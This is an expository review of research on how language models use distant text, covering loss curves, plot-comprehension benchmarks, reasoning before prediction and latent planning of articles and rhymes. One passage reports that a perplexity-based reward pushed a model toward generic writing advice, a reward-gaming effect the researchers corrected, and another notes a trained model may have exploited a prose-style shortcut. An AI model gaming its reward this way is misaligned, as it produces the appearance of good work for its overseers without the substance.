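*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that larger models did better at every position in a 1,024-token context except the first, which has no text before it. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) compared four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the first 500 tokens of *New York Times* articles. The larger models had lower losses throughout, but loss changed with position in much the same way at all four sizes.

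Over longer contexts, the shape of the loss curve differed with model size. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended Meta's Llama 2 models to contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. At each size, the loss fit a constant plus a part that shrinks as a power of the context length. That part shrank faster in larger models. In the largest, with 70 billion parameters, each doubling of the context multiplied it by about 0.7, which removes about three quarters of it between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. Hilberg's 1/√*N* gives almost the same factor, 0.71, but his curve approaches zero and this one approaches a constant. A curve that seems to fall slowly towards zero may instead be falling quickly towards a constant above zero, and it takes very long contexts to tell which.

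A worse model can have a steeper loss curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with one that applied some of its layers twice and so had fewer distinct parameters. The second model's loss fell more between early and late tokens, but it started higher and was still higher at the end of the text. Someone who looked only at the size of the drop would conclude that the weaker predictor was better at using context.

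The most useful recent evidence on model size comes from *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on tokens that depend on distant text. The researchers used a separate reference model to find such tokens in long government reports. A token qualified if the reference model predicted it reasonably well from the full 32,000-token context and gave it more than seven times the probability it had with only a nearby stretch of about 4,000 tokens. They trained 109 versions of a model, varying its size (31 million to 821 million parameters), the amount of ordinary training on short sequences, and the amount of further training on long ones.

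The logarithm of their error measure, which is simply the average loss on these tokens, followed a sum of separate terms:

A/N^α + B/S^b + C/L^c + constant.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *S* the number of short-sequence training tokens and *L* the number of long-sequence ones. The other letters are fitted numbers. Each of the three terms shrinks smoothly as its quantity grows. When Qiao and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models, it predicted the loss of a model more than three times as large with an average error below 2%. Formulas they tried in which the three quantities interacted predicted less well overall.

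Within the tested range, there is no sign that models must reach a certain size before they can use distant text at all. If they did, a sum like this would fit badly. Even small models benefit somewhat, and the benefit grows with size. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because its fitted constant is negative and would eventually imply a loss below zero. The largest models in the study were also tiny by current standards.

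The term for long-sequence training qualifies the rule about n* because more text helps a model look further back only if the text comes in long enough sequences. A model trained on 4,000-token sequences never practices using a clue from 20,000 tokens earlier. One model with 1.22 billion total parameters kept improving on long-context tasks through roughly 100 billion tokens of long-sequence training, with no clear leveling off.

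Training on longer sequences can also make predictions worse. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), lengthening the training window at first improved next-token prediction on three standard collections of text, then harmed it. The best window tended to be longer for collections with longer passages. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, even modest models trained on 8-token contexts beat the largest model trained on 1,024-token contexts at predicting the first few tokens of a text, because all their capacity could go to those tokens.

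Memory also limits how far back text helps. Chen and colleagues proved that the size of a model's stored record of the first half of a text limits how much information the model can carry into the second half. A transformer's record grows with the text, while the record in Mamba, a rival design, has a fixed size. On old books, a GPT-2-style transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted equally well at early positions, but the transformer did better at later ones. A transformer with 355 million parameters was behind a Mamba model with 790 million at early positions but caught up later in the text.

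### What does distant text contribute?

A falling code length shows statistical benefit, the first of the three grades of use. It doesn't show whether the model used the text's argument or only its topic.

Scheibner and colleagues discuss an explanation from physics called a mean-field model, in which distant words don't influence one another directly but all depend on something that stays the same throughout the text. Suppose that documents contain only the letters *a* and *b*. Half of them come from bag A, in which 90% of the letters are *a*, and half come from bag B, in which 90% are *b*. The writer chooses a bag once and then draws each letter from it at random. Before seeing any letters, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. This falls to an average of 0.68 bits after one letter and 0.59 after two, and gradually approaches 0.47, the uncertainty that remains when the reader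 knows which bag the writer chose. The first letter has no effect on the fiftieth, but it still helps the reader predict it because it is evidence about the bag.

In a real document, the bag might correspond to the topic, the genre or the author's style. These are all slow variables, and a model that inferred them and kept updating its estimate would be tracking them. If there are only two very different bags, more text stops helping after a few letters, but if there are a great many similar ones, a reader could keep refining the estimate for thousands of words.

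Evidence from the start of documents fits this well. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-2's surprisal at each word dropped sharply over the opening of an article and then stayed level or changed only slowly. Giving the model the headline made the first words much easier to predict but made almost no difference after 100 words, presumably because the article itself had made the subject clear by then. Further training on a newspaper's articles also helped most at the beginning, where the model would otherwise have to infer the kind of text.

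Topic can't fully explain the later gains. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that, if code length has no plateau, the uncertainty left after identifying the bag must be less than half a bit per character. This is about 2.4 bits per token, equivalent to a choice among roughly five equally likely tokens. Knowing that an article is about wolves doesn't narrow OLMo 2's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens down to five. Grammar and the neighbouring words would have to do most of that narrowing, and the hidden variable would have to include much more than a subject.

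Earlier text may help partly by showing how the document builds its sentences. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, starts from randomly generated grammars, each a set of rules for expanding one symbol into others (for example, "sentence" into a noun phrase and a verb phrase). He supposes that each document has its own settings for these rules and that a reader learns a setting when the document first uses the rule. Nearly every rule is new at first, but new rules appear less often as the document goes on, so the reader learns less from each further stretch of text.

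The resulting formula closely fits most of the curves of Scheibner and colleagues over a wide range of distances. It also gives each curve a floor, between 0.69 and 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry, which contradicts the interpretation that there is no plateau. But the evidence for a floor is weakest at the longest distances, where it matters most. For Llama and Qwen3, the measured code length kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while De Giuli's curve was already flattening. De Giuli also read the data off the published graphs by hand and adjusted some of the fits. The formula fits almost as well if each rule supplies a twentieth as much information and the grammar is much larger. The curves therefore suggest that documents have some hidden settings that readers pick up gradually, but they don't show that these settings are rules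 of grammar.

Repetition is a simpler source of gains. Transformers use components called attention heads to fetch information from earlier tokens. Some of them, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. If an article has already mentioned "Ursula Vandermeer", an induction head can help the model predict "Vandermeer" the next time "Ursula" appears. When Kapl and colleagues disabled the heads that scored highest on this behaviour, the loss rose on tokens around 500 positions into a text and beyond, so copying accounts for some of the benefit of context at these distances. Copying would also help explain why a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain, since a repeated name can leave only one candidate, while a topic makes many words slightly more likely.

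Exact recall seems to matter less over very long distances. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models to read books with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A standard transformer could look up any earlier token, while their design could look up only the last 8,000 and compressed what it had read by updating some of its parameters as it read. Their design predicted the next token slightly better than the standard transformer at every position, though the two were almost equal near the end of the context.

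When a number was hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard transformer found it 86% of the time and the compressing model 5%. So on ordinary books, a model can get nearly all the benefit of distant text without being able to look up an arbitrary detail. The compressed record still has to be large enough. When Tandon and colleagues let a smaller model update only one or three of its 24 layers, it fell behind the standard transformer as the context grew, but it kept up when it could update six.

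The experiment makes it unlikely that verbatim lookup explains most of the gain, but topic, style, recurring names and the state of the plot could still explain it. The hidden number was irrelevant to everything around it, and compression is supposed to discard irrelevant material. A character's name, or the fact that she has a brother in Leeds, comes up again and affects later sentences, so the compressing model may well have kept it.

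The case for structure is more speculative. Zhong and colleagues had language models divide 925 stories from Reddit into a few coherent chunks, then repeatedly divide those chunks down to small groups of words. This gave each story a tree with the main idea at the top. They compared these trees with a mathematical model in which the divisions fall at random, and calculated how much information it takes to specify such a tree. With at most four chunks per division, it takes about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A language model's average loss on the same stories was 2.56 nats per token. Children's stories had simpler trees and lower losses, and poetry had more branching and higher losses.

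The match is striking, but it doesn't show that one quantity causes the other. Specifying where a story divides is a different task from predicting its words, and none of this tests whether a model that can identify these divisions predicts the next word any better. The stories were also at most about 2,500 tokens long.

Average loss is a poor way to detect whether a model is using a plot. Suppose a model reads a detective novel of 100,000 tokens and works out the murderer from the clues, which lowers its loss on the name by the full 3 bits when the detective reveals it. Averaged over the whole book, that is a reduction of 0.00003 bits per token. Researchers would not notice so small a change in a curve of loss against position, even if the model identified the murderer in every novel it read.

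## Do language models use the plot of a long story to predict its next words?

In a mystery novel, the murderer's name depends on the plot, but it is one token in perhaps 100,000, and most of the others depend little on the plot. Suppose a heroine sells her horse in chapter three and sets off for the village "on foot" in chapter twenty. A reader who remembers the sale can predict "foot", but so can a reader who has seen only the previous sentence, where mud soaks through her boots. Novelists keep reminding readers of what matters, so nearby words provide much of the same information as the plot. To find out whether a model uses the plot, researchers need either the rare tokens that nearby words leave uncertain or a different kind of test.

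### How many tokens need distant text?

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for tokens that depend on distant text in long government reports. They used the same comparison and cut-off as Qiao and colleagues, and found that fewer than 10% of tokens became more than seven times as likely when the model was given the distant text. Some of these tokens were still very hard to predict from the full text, so Fang and colleagues kept only those with a probability of at least about 14% and called these key tokens. On a retrieval test where they knew which tokens held the answer, the two conditions together identified those tokens with 98% accuracy.

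Developers often advertise a long-context model's perplexity, which rises with the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Across the models compared in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Fang et al., 2024), perplexity on all tokens had almost no relation to scores on LongBench, a set of tasks about long documents (a correlation of −0.18), while perplexity on the key tokens had a correlation of −0.96. The paper also reports that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for far longer texts. A model can therefore predict well on average while making little use of distant text.

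Fang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on old books, giving up to five times the usual weight to tokens that distant text made more likely. After 100 training steps, the model could retrieve one line out of 1,350 in 46% of cases, compared with 24% after ordinary training. Both methods still scored the model's predictions one token at a time. Ordinary training may leave some long-horizon knowledge unlearned because it helps predict so few tokens.

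Results for books are more mixed than those for government reports. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, ran three models on six books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts, and repeatedly doubled the context. When the context grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000, the model Yi gave a higher probability to 53% of the tokens and a lower one to 44%. From 32,000 to 64,000, the figures were 40% and 35%. Distant text therefore changes many predictions slightly, and worsens nearly as many as it improves. From 2,000 tokens to 64,000, Yi's average loss fell by about 0.13 bits per token.

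With more context, predictions improved most for nouns and adjectives, and more for the first token of a word than for the rest of it. They also tended to improve more where the added text contained the phrase the model was in the middle of predicting. Names and recurring objects would produce this pattern whether or not the model followed the story. The models also became more confident with more context, even when they were wrong.

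Plot tokens must be a small part of the key tokens, since a key token in a government report may be just the name of an agency. So few tokens are hard to measure. A twist in a novel might determine two or three tokens, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores occasionally spiked to extreme values.

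### What models can answer about a plot

Researchers can avoid the shortage of plot tokens by asking the model about the story, but the question gives the model a hint. For example, "Does she still own a horse?" directs it to the sale in chapter three. When the model is only predicting the next word of chapter twenty, it has to identify the sale as relevant without that hint. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can extract the plot when prompted, but not whether it uses the plot unprompted.

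Early models often failed to identify a story's culprit even when asked directly. *True Detective* (2022) tests this with multiple-choice puzzles of around 1,200 words. GPT-3.5 did little better than chance. GPT-4 did better but still scored below the human average of 47%. Given a correct chain of reasoning that left out only the final step, GPT-4 solved 83% of the puzzles, while GPT-3 still often failed. GPT-3 evidently had trouble with the last inference as well as with collecting the clues.

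The most careful test on whole novels is NoCha, which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) describe in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Readers of 67 books, averaging 127,000 tokens, wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. The model reads the book and judges each claim separately. It scores only if it gets both claims in a pair right, so guessing earns 25%. In one pair on NoCha's page, the true claim is that a character fails to work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, and the false claim is that she succeeds. She fails because the object is the cure for a poison, not a key.

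GPT-4o had the best score on NoCha, 55.8%, and every model with downloadable weights scored below chance. Human readers agreed with the intended labels about 97% of the time. Annotators judged that 48% of a sample of pairs required reasoning over the entire book. The leading models averaged 42% on these pairs, compared with 60% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle. Command R, a model with 35 billion parameters, was much better at finding a detail than at following a story. It found a planted sentence in a long text 98% of the time but scored only about 20% on NoCha.

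Those scores date from the first half of 2024, and far stronger models have since appeared. *Narrative World Model* (July 2026) tested two of them on 176 questions about long fiction. Given the right chapter, Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. Opus had also vetted the questions, so its perfect score is unsurprising, and Gemini's score is better evidence. When a separate search system had to find the evidence, the scores fell to 90% and 84% with the best system and below 20% with basic ones. Understanding the relevant chapter is therefore no longer the obstacle for these models. The test doesn't show how well they would do with a whole novel and no help finding the chapter.

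Finding plot holes comes closer to testing a deep model, because a contradiction may appear only when the reader works out what earlier events imply. For *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) took short stories from Project Gutenberg and picked a fact from the first act of each. They had a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, a girl with no bed might later return to her small bed. After people had checked the altered stories, models were given a set of stories, half of which contained an error, and had to say whether each one did.

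| Model | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| English majors | 76% | not measured |

A program that looked for contradictions between pairs of sentences scored 53% on the short stories, so the task takes more than spotting two sentences that clash. Larger and newer models generally did better, but even the best was not far above chance on stories less than a twentieth the length of a novel. These models, too, are from 2024 and early 2025.

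A model may also score low because its training didn't reward it for checking the plot. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it for correct answers. It had scored 57% on the short stories before this training, and afterward it scored 89% on about 60 stories held back for testing, which is suspiciously far above the English majors' score. One variant averaged only eight tokens per answer and still scored 85%, so it may have learned to check the plot internally. But a language model had rewritten the later acts of every flawed story and none of the sound ones, so the trained models could also have identified the flawed ones by a change in prose style.

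### Has the model already read the book?

A model that remembers the ending of a novel doesn't need to follow the clues. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, asked models to name the culprit in published mysteries and then repeated the test with the characters' names changed. GPT-4o named the right culprit in 84% of stories, and changing the names lowered its accuracy by only about 1% to 3%, as *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports. This small drop doesn't rule out memory, because a famous plot is recognisable under other names. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from another benchmark's novels, in which the names had been altered, it recognised the originals and identified what had changed. The drop is also hard to interpret because Gupta's models did worst when the new names belonged to well-known people or characters, which might have distracted them. The models also read the story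 before answering, so they could presumably take the name from the detective's explanation.

NoCha relies on recent books instead. All but four of its 67 came out in 2023 or 2024, too late for most of the models to have learned much about them. Newer models have probably trained on those novels, or at least on reviews of them, so a high score from a 2026 model on the same books would mean less than it would have in 2024. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private and plan to add new books.

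Another option is to use unpublished stories. MuSR, a benchmark that Ahuja and colleagues discuss, generates murder mysteries from templates, which prevents memorisation but makes the stories more uniform than human ones. Ahuja's edited tales are also new, but memorisation could still help with them, because a model that has memorised the original fairy tale may detect that the second half has changed without detecting that it contradicts the first.

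If a model has memorised the ending of a mystery, working out the culprit from the clues doesn't improve its predictions. Training therefore rewards following a plot mainly on stories that the model hasn't memorised.

### Rewarding a model for reasoning before it predicts

In normal pre-training, a model does a fixed amount of computation before each prediction, however hard the token is to predict. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a model write out its reasoning first. It makes eight attempts at each chosen position, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the text that comes next and 0 otherwise. Reasoning about every token would waste computation, so they used a small model to find the uncertain tokens and skipped the rest.

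They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on competition maths problems with their solutions. Before this training, the model predicted the hardest tokens correctly 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 20.4% when it guessed directly. After training, it reasoned first and was right 23.8% of the time. Its average accuracy across difficulty levels matched that of a model more than twice its size that guessed directly, and its accuracy kept rising with more training.

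A model that reasons better about the next token can still rely on fast cues, such as the last few words. In a sample published by Dong and colleagues, the model writes that a lesson on vectors has introduced the topic, given the formulas and is about to show the calculation. It then lists common phrases that follow "we can go over some", such as "examples" and "steps". The model is tracking the structure of the lesson, but the phrase list needs only the last few words. Mathematical solutions also differ greatly from novels, although *RLP* (2025) describes a similar method that works on any text.

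### Predicting the next chapter

The most direct link between plot and prediction comes from Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. They used 30 books published in or after 2024. At each chapter, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, notes on three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the same model then reads the real next chapter, and the reward depends on how much the plan lowers its perplexity:

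improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100.

If the plan lowers perplexity from 10 to 9.9, the improvement is 1%, or about 0.0145 bits per token, which adds up to 29 bits over a 2,000-token chapter. An improvement below 0.05% gets no reward. From there, the reward rises in steps to its maximum at 2%.

On the test books, the trained model's plans improved perplexity by 1.68% for science fiction and 0.60% for historical fiction. Before training, the figures were 0.68% and −0.33%, so some of the untrained model's plans made the real chapter harder to predict. There were only four test books, so the differences between genres may just reflect the particular books chosen. The frozen model also wrote chapters from the plans. Human judges preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to those based on the untrained model's, with an estimated probability of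 65%, but they almost always preferred the real chapter to any of these.

A plan can lower perplexity even if it has nothing to do with the plot. Gurung and colleagues found in their later paper that this reward led the model towards generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They therefore subtracted from the reward a share of the improvement that the same plan brought to a random chapter from another book. Under the new reward, plans became more varied and specific, and the score on unseen books rose from 0.07 to 0.67. In one example, the model starts from notes that a character called Rose is rebellious and sarcastic, and infers that she will probably provoke Miss Wellwood and cause a confrontation. The model is using Rose's temperament, a slow variable, to predict the words of a particular scene.

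The summaries gave the model the plot, and the sketch covered the whole book, including the ending, so the model didn't have to discover the plot itself. It learned to work out what a known plot implies for the next few thousand words. It did this on request, so the result isn't evidence that a model makes such inferences silently during ordinary prediction.

If anything, the result suggests that this model often didn't use the plot. The frozen copy had the same summaries and character notes with or without the plan. If it had already drawn the right conclusions from them as it predicted each word, a plan based on the same material should have added almost nothing. Some of the gain may come from the plan repeating useful words close to where they help prediction, but the rest comes from information that the 7-billion-parameter model could work out in writing but didn't use unprompted. Human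 judges found that a 3-billion-parameter version gained less from the same training.

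## At what model size do next-token predictors start to look ahead?

Gurung and Lapata's model predicted the next chapter better after writing out a plan. A model can also predict later text without writing anything down, and next-token training sometimes rewards this directly.

Suppose the text so far is "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. If "an" follows one time in five in sentences like this, a model that ignores the noun should give it a probability of 0.2, and its loss when "an" appears is 2.3 bits. A model that predicts the noun is probably "accountant" might give "an" a probability of 0.9, which cuts the loss to 0.15 bits. So a model trained only to predict the next token can lower its loss by also predicting the token after it.

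Training can also encourage preparation that doesn't help predict the next token, because training adjusts a transformer's computation at each position to reduce errors on later tokens too.

### Preparing for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this preparation matters. They considered two reasons why earlier computation might help with later tokens. The first is pre-caching, in which a model computes something because it is likely to help later, even though it doesn't help with the current token. For example, the model might retrieve the location of the Eiffel Tower just before the word "is". The second is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the results happen to be useful again. Recognising that a sentence is about a woman, for instance, may help a model predict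 the next verb and then "she" ten words later.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at token *j*, and let θᵢ be the parameters as used at token *i*. (The parameters are the same at every token, but the index shows where each adjustment comes from.) The gradient ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ shows how a small change in the parameters at token *i* would change the loss at token *j*. Ordinary training adds up these gradients for every *i* ≤ *j*. A text of three tokens has six of them. Three have *i* = *j* and change the computation at a token to improve the prediction made there. The other three have *i* < *j* and change the computation at an earlier token to reduce the loss at a later one.

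Myopic training leaves out the terms with *i* < *j*. A myopic model can still read the results of earlier computation, but training never adjusts that computation to help predict later tokens. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the normal model's loss. If it is close to zero, computation trained only for the current prediction also serves later ones well enough, as the breadcrumbs explanation holds.

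They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching ought to matter. At each step the network receives a random number *x*ₙ and the result of a weighted coin flip, which comes up heads with probability *p*. On tails, the right answer is just *x*ₙ. On heads, it is a sum over the ten previous numbers:

sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀).

Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a network with only two layers. It is much easier to calculate one sine at each step, store it, and add up the stored values when the coin comes up heads. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, so myopic training does not favor storing it.

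The normally trained network learned to store the sines. Its loss, divided by *p* to make rare and frequent sums comparable, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic network's was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a program that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. The normally trained network stored the sines even at the lowest setting, *p* = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten flips comes up heads, so most of the stored sines were never used.

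The effect on real text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic model 3.40. A version that could use only the current token reached 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore reduced the normal model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%, without pre-caching.

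The normal model also lost little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. When Wu and colleagues gave its earlier results to another model and trained that model only to predict the current token, the loss fell by just 0.02 nats. The myopic model did slightly better than the normal one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier computation to use, but it soon fell behind.

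Wu and colleagues then tested eight Pythia models, which are open research models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They continued training each one in both ways on the same 10 million passages. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap widened with size. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had already gone through normal training, so the larger ones may have had more pre-caching to unlearn.

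Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already seen a similar trend. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, they trained four normal and four myopic models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. At the smallest size, the myopic model performed almost as well as the normal one, and the gap widened as the models grew. The researchers gave no figures and warned readers not to treat these informal runs as strong evidence. Still, two groups found trends in the same direction, and neither found a size at which preparation suddenly began.

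The myopia gap doesn't measure the lookahead in the accountant example. Training rewards even a myopic model for anticipating the noun before it chooses the article, because the noun helps it predict the article, which is the token it is scored on at that step.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this case directly. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also lead the model to choose earlier words that fit, which they call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and go on to write it, but it would write "is" first whatever the capital was called. That is forward planning without backward planning.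 (Reading a future word from a model's internal state isn't enough, because the model may not be using that information.)

The test used five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model predicted "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but this takes no planning because "a" is the more common article. On the "an" examples, the two smallest models always predicted "a". The 4-billion model got some right, the 8-billion model got more right, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% right.

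Even the smallest models produced the intended noun in more than half of cases when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, so the noun was usually available to them. In a second task, the model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows. Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the answer didn't affect the verb, which comes one word before the number.

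On this task, the 4-billion-parameter model chose "is" correctly slightly less often than chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model always got it right. The threshold was 8 billion parameters for "is" and 14 billion for "an", in the same family of models and with the same look-ahead distance of one word. In a Spanish version, where the article has to match the gender of the coming noun, no model got more than 60% of the "la" examples right.

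To look for a mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that re-express part of a model's computation as a large set of features, most of them inactive on any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. These features activated others that raised the probability of "an".

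Interventions confirmed that these features influenced the choice of article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched them off in examples a model had got right, the probability of the correct article fell. When they made them five times as strong in examples it had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, whereas strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help. The fall and the rise both appeared almost entirely on the "an" examples, where the model has to override its tendency to write "a".

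The interventions also worked on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models have part of the same mechanism. Many planning features were active in these models when they succeeded on an "an" example, and far fewer when they failed. The smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it succeeded or failed. In this family, the ability to look ahead seems to develop gradually as models more reliably represent the coming word.

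Producing "an accountant" might not show planning if the phrase is effectively a single unit, like a long word that contains a space. It would then take no more planning than spelling out "accountant" in two pieces. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models handled "is 1" in much the same way, though that phrase is hard to see as a unit. They also tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly. When they froze all the other features, strengthening the "accountant" features harmed predictions about as often as it helped, so the model seems to take an intermediate step from the noun to the article.

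These Qwen-3 models had been trained further as assistants, but the versions that had only gone through pre-training did slightly better on "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. Next-token training is evidently enough to teach a model to look one word ahead. In the example about dogs, only the assistants came to choose "is" reliably, perhaps because their later training included a lot of mathematics.

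### Looking ahead to a rhyme

A rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead, because the rhyme comes at the end of the second line. A poet who wants to end on "rabbit" has to choose the earlier words in that line so that "rabbit" makes sense there.

Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is unpublished, seems to look ahead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, so this was backward planning as well as forward planning. However, Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence came from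 a few examples in one closed model.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 and mostly didn't find it. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound, the 8-billion and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features helped determine the ending. The intervention also changed the middle of the second line.

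But the new wording didn't make the model any more likely to produce the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the rewritten one, then had the model fill it in while they continued to steer it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. The larger Qwen-3 models seem to start the second line with little information about how it will end. As the end approaches, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

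The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in children's stories sometimes produced a phrase that led up to the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs made sense, contained the chosen word and had earlier words that prepared for it.

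Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method, which they tested on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal state at the final word of many lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and calculated the difference. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's state at one word of a new poem and let the model continue. After a line ending in "wing", Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

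To find out whether the second line led up to its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word from what was left of the second line. Every model chose a word with the right sound more often than chance. The models did about as well on lines from steered poems as on ordinary ones, so the steering had affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Some of this may reflect a change of subject, since "night", "light" and "bright" tend to appear in the same poems.

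Their test with questions avoids that problem. They used pairs of answers such as "eye" and "heart", which need different articles. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models. They conclude that planning exists in models as small as 1 billion parameters, although it is weaker there.

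In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where in the text a model keeps information about the rhyme. They ran each model on two nearly identical poems, whose first lines ended in "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's internal state at a single token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". In one success, the model finished the "fright" poem with "and hoped that someone would appear".

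Ma and Rui tested 14 models. Copying the state at the rhyme word worked in most of them, but copying it at the line break worked only in Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, where the rhyme changed in 67% of attempts. The rate was 7% or less in every other model, including 2% in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Yet in the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. The 67% is rough because they used only five pairs of poems, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

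### Why the thresholds disagree

These studies put the start of looking ahead anywhere from about a hundred million parameters to 27 billion, because they tested for different things.

| What the test requires | Smallest model that passed |
|---|---|
| Pre-caching lowers the loss | 124 million parameters (GPT-2) |
| Steering changes the final word and the words leading up to it | 1 billion |
| The model writes "is" before "1" without help | 8 billion (Qwen-3) |
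| The model gets over 80% of "an" examples right without help | 14 billion (Qwen-3) |
| A steered second line makes its new rhyme easier to reach | none up to 14 billion (Qwen-3) |
| Changing the state at the line break changes the rhyme | 27 billion (Gemma 3), but not 70 billion (Llama 3.1) |

The steering test detects weak tendencies. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.1 when the coming noun is "heart" and 0.3 when it is "eye". Over hundreds of answers, Maar and colleagues would detect the noun's effect on the article. But the model still prefers "a" in both cases, so Hanna and Ameisen would mark it wrong on every "an" example. The planning features in their 4-billion-parameter model similarly push in the right direction, but often too weakly to change the answer.

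The two teams also tested the second line differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. That push may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme whatever the rest of the line said, which would hide any effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the push, so their test could detect even a slight bias in the wording.

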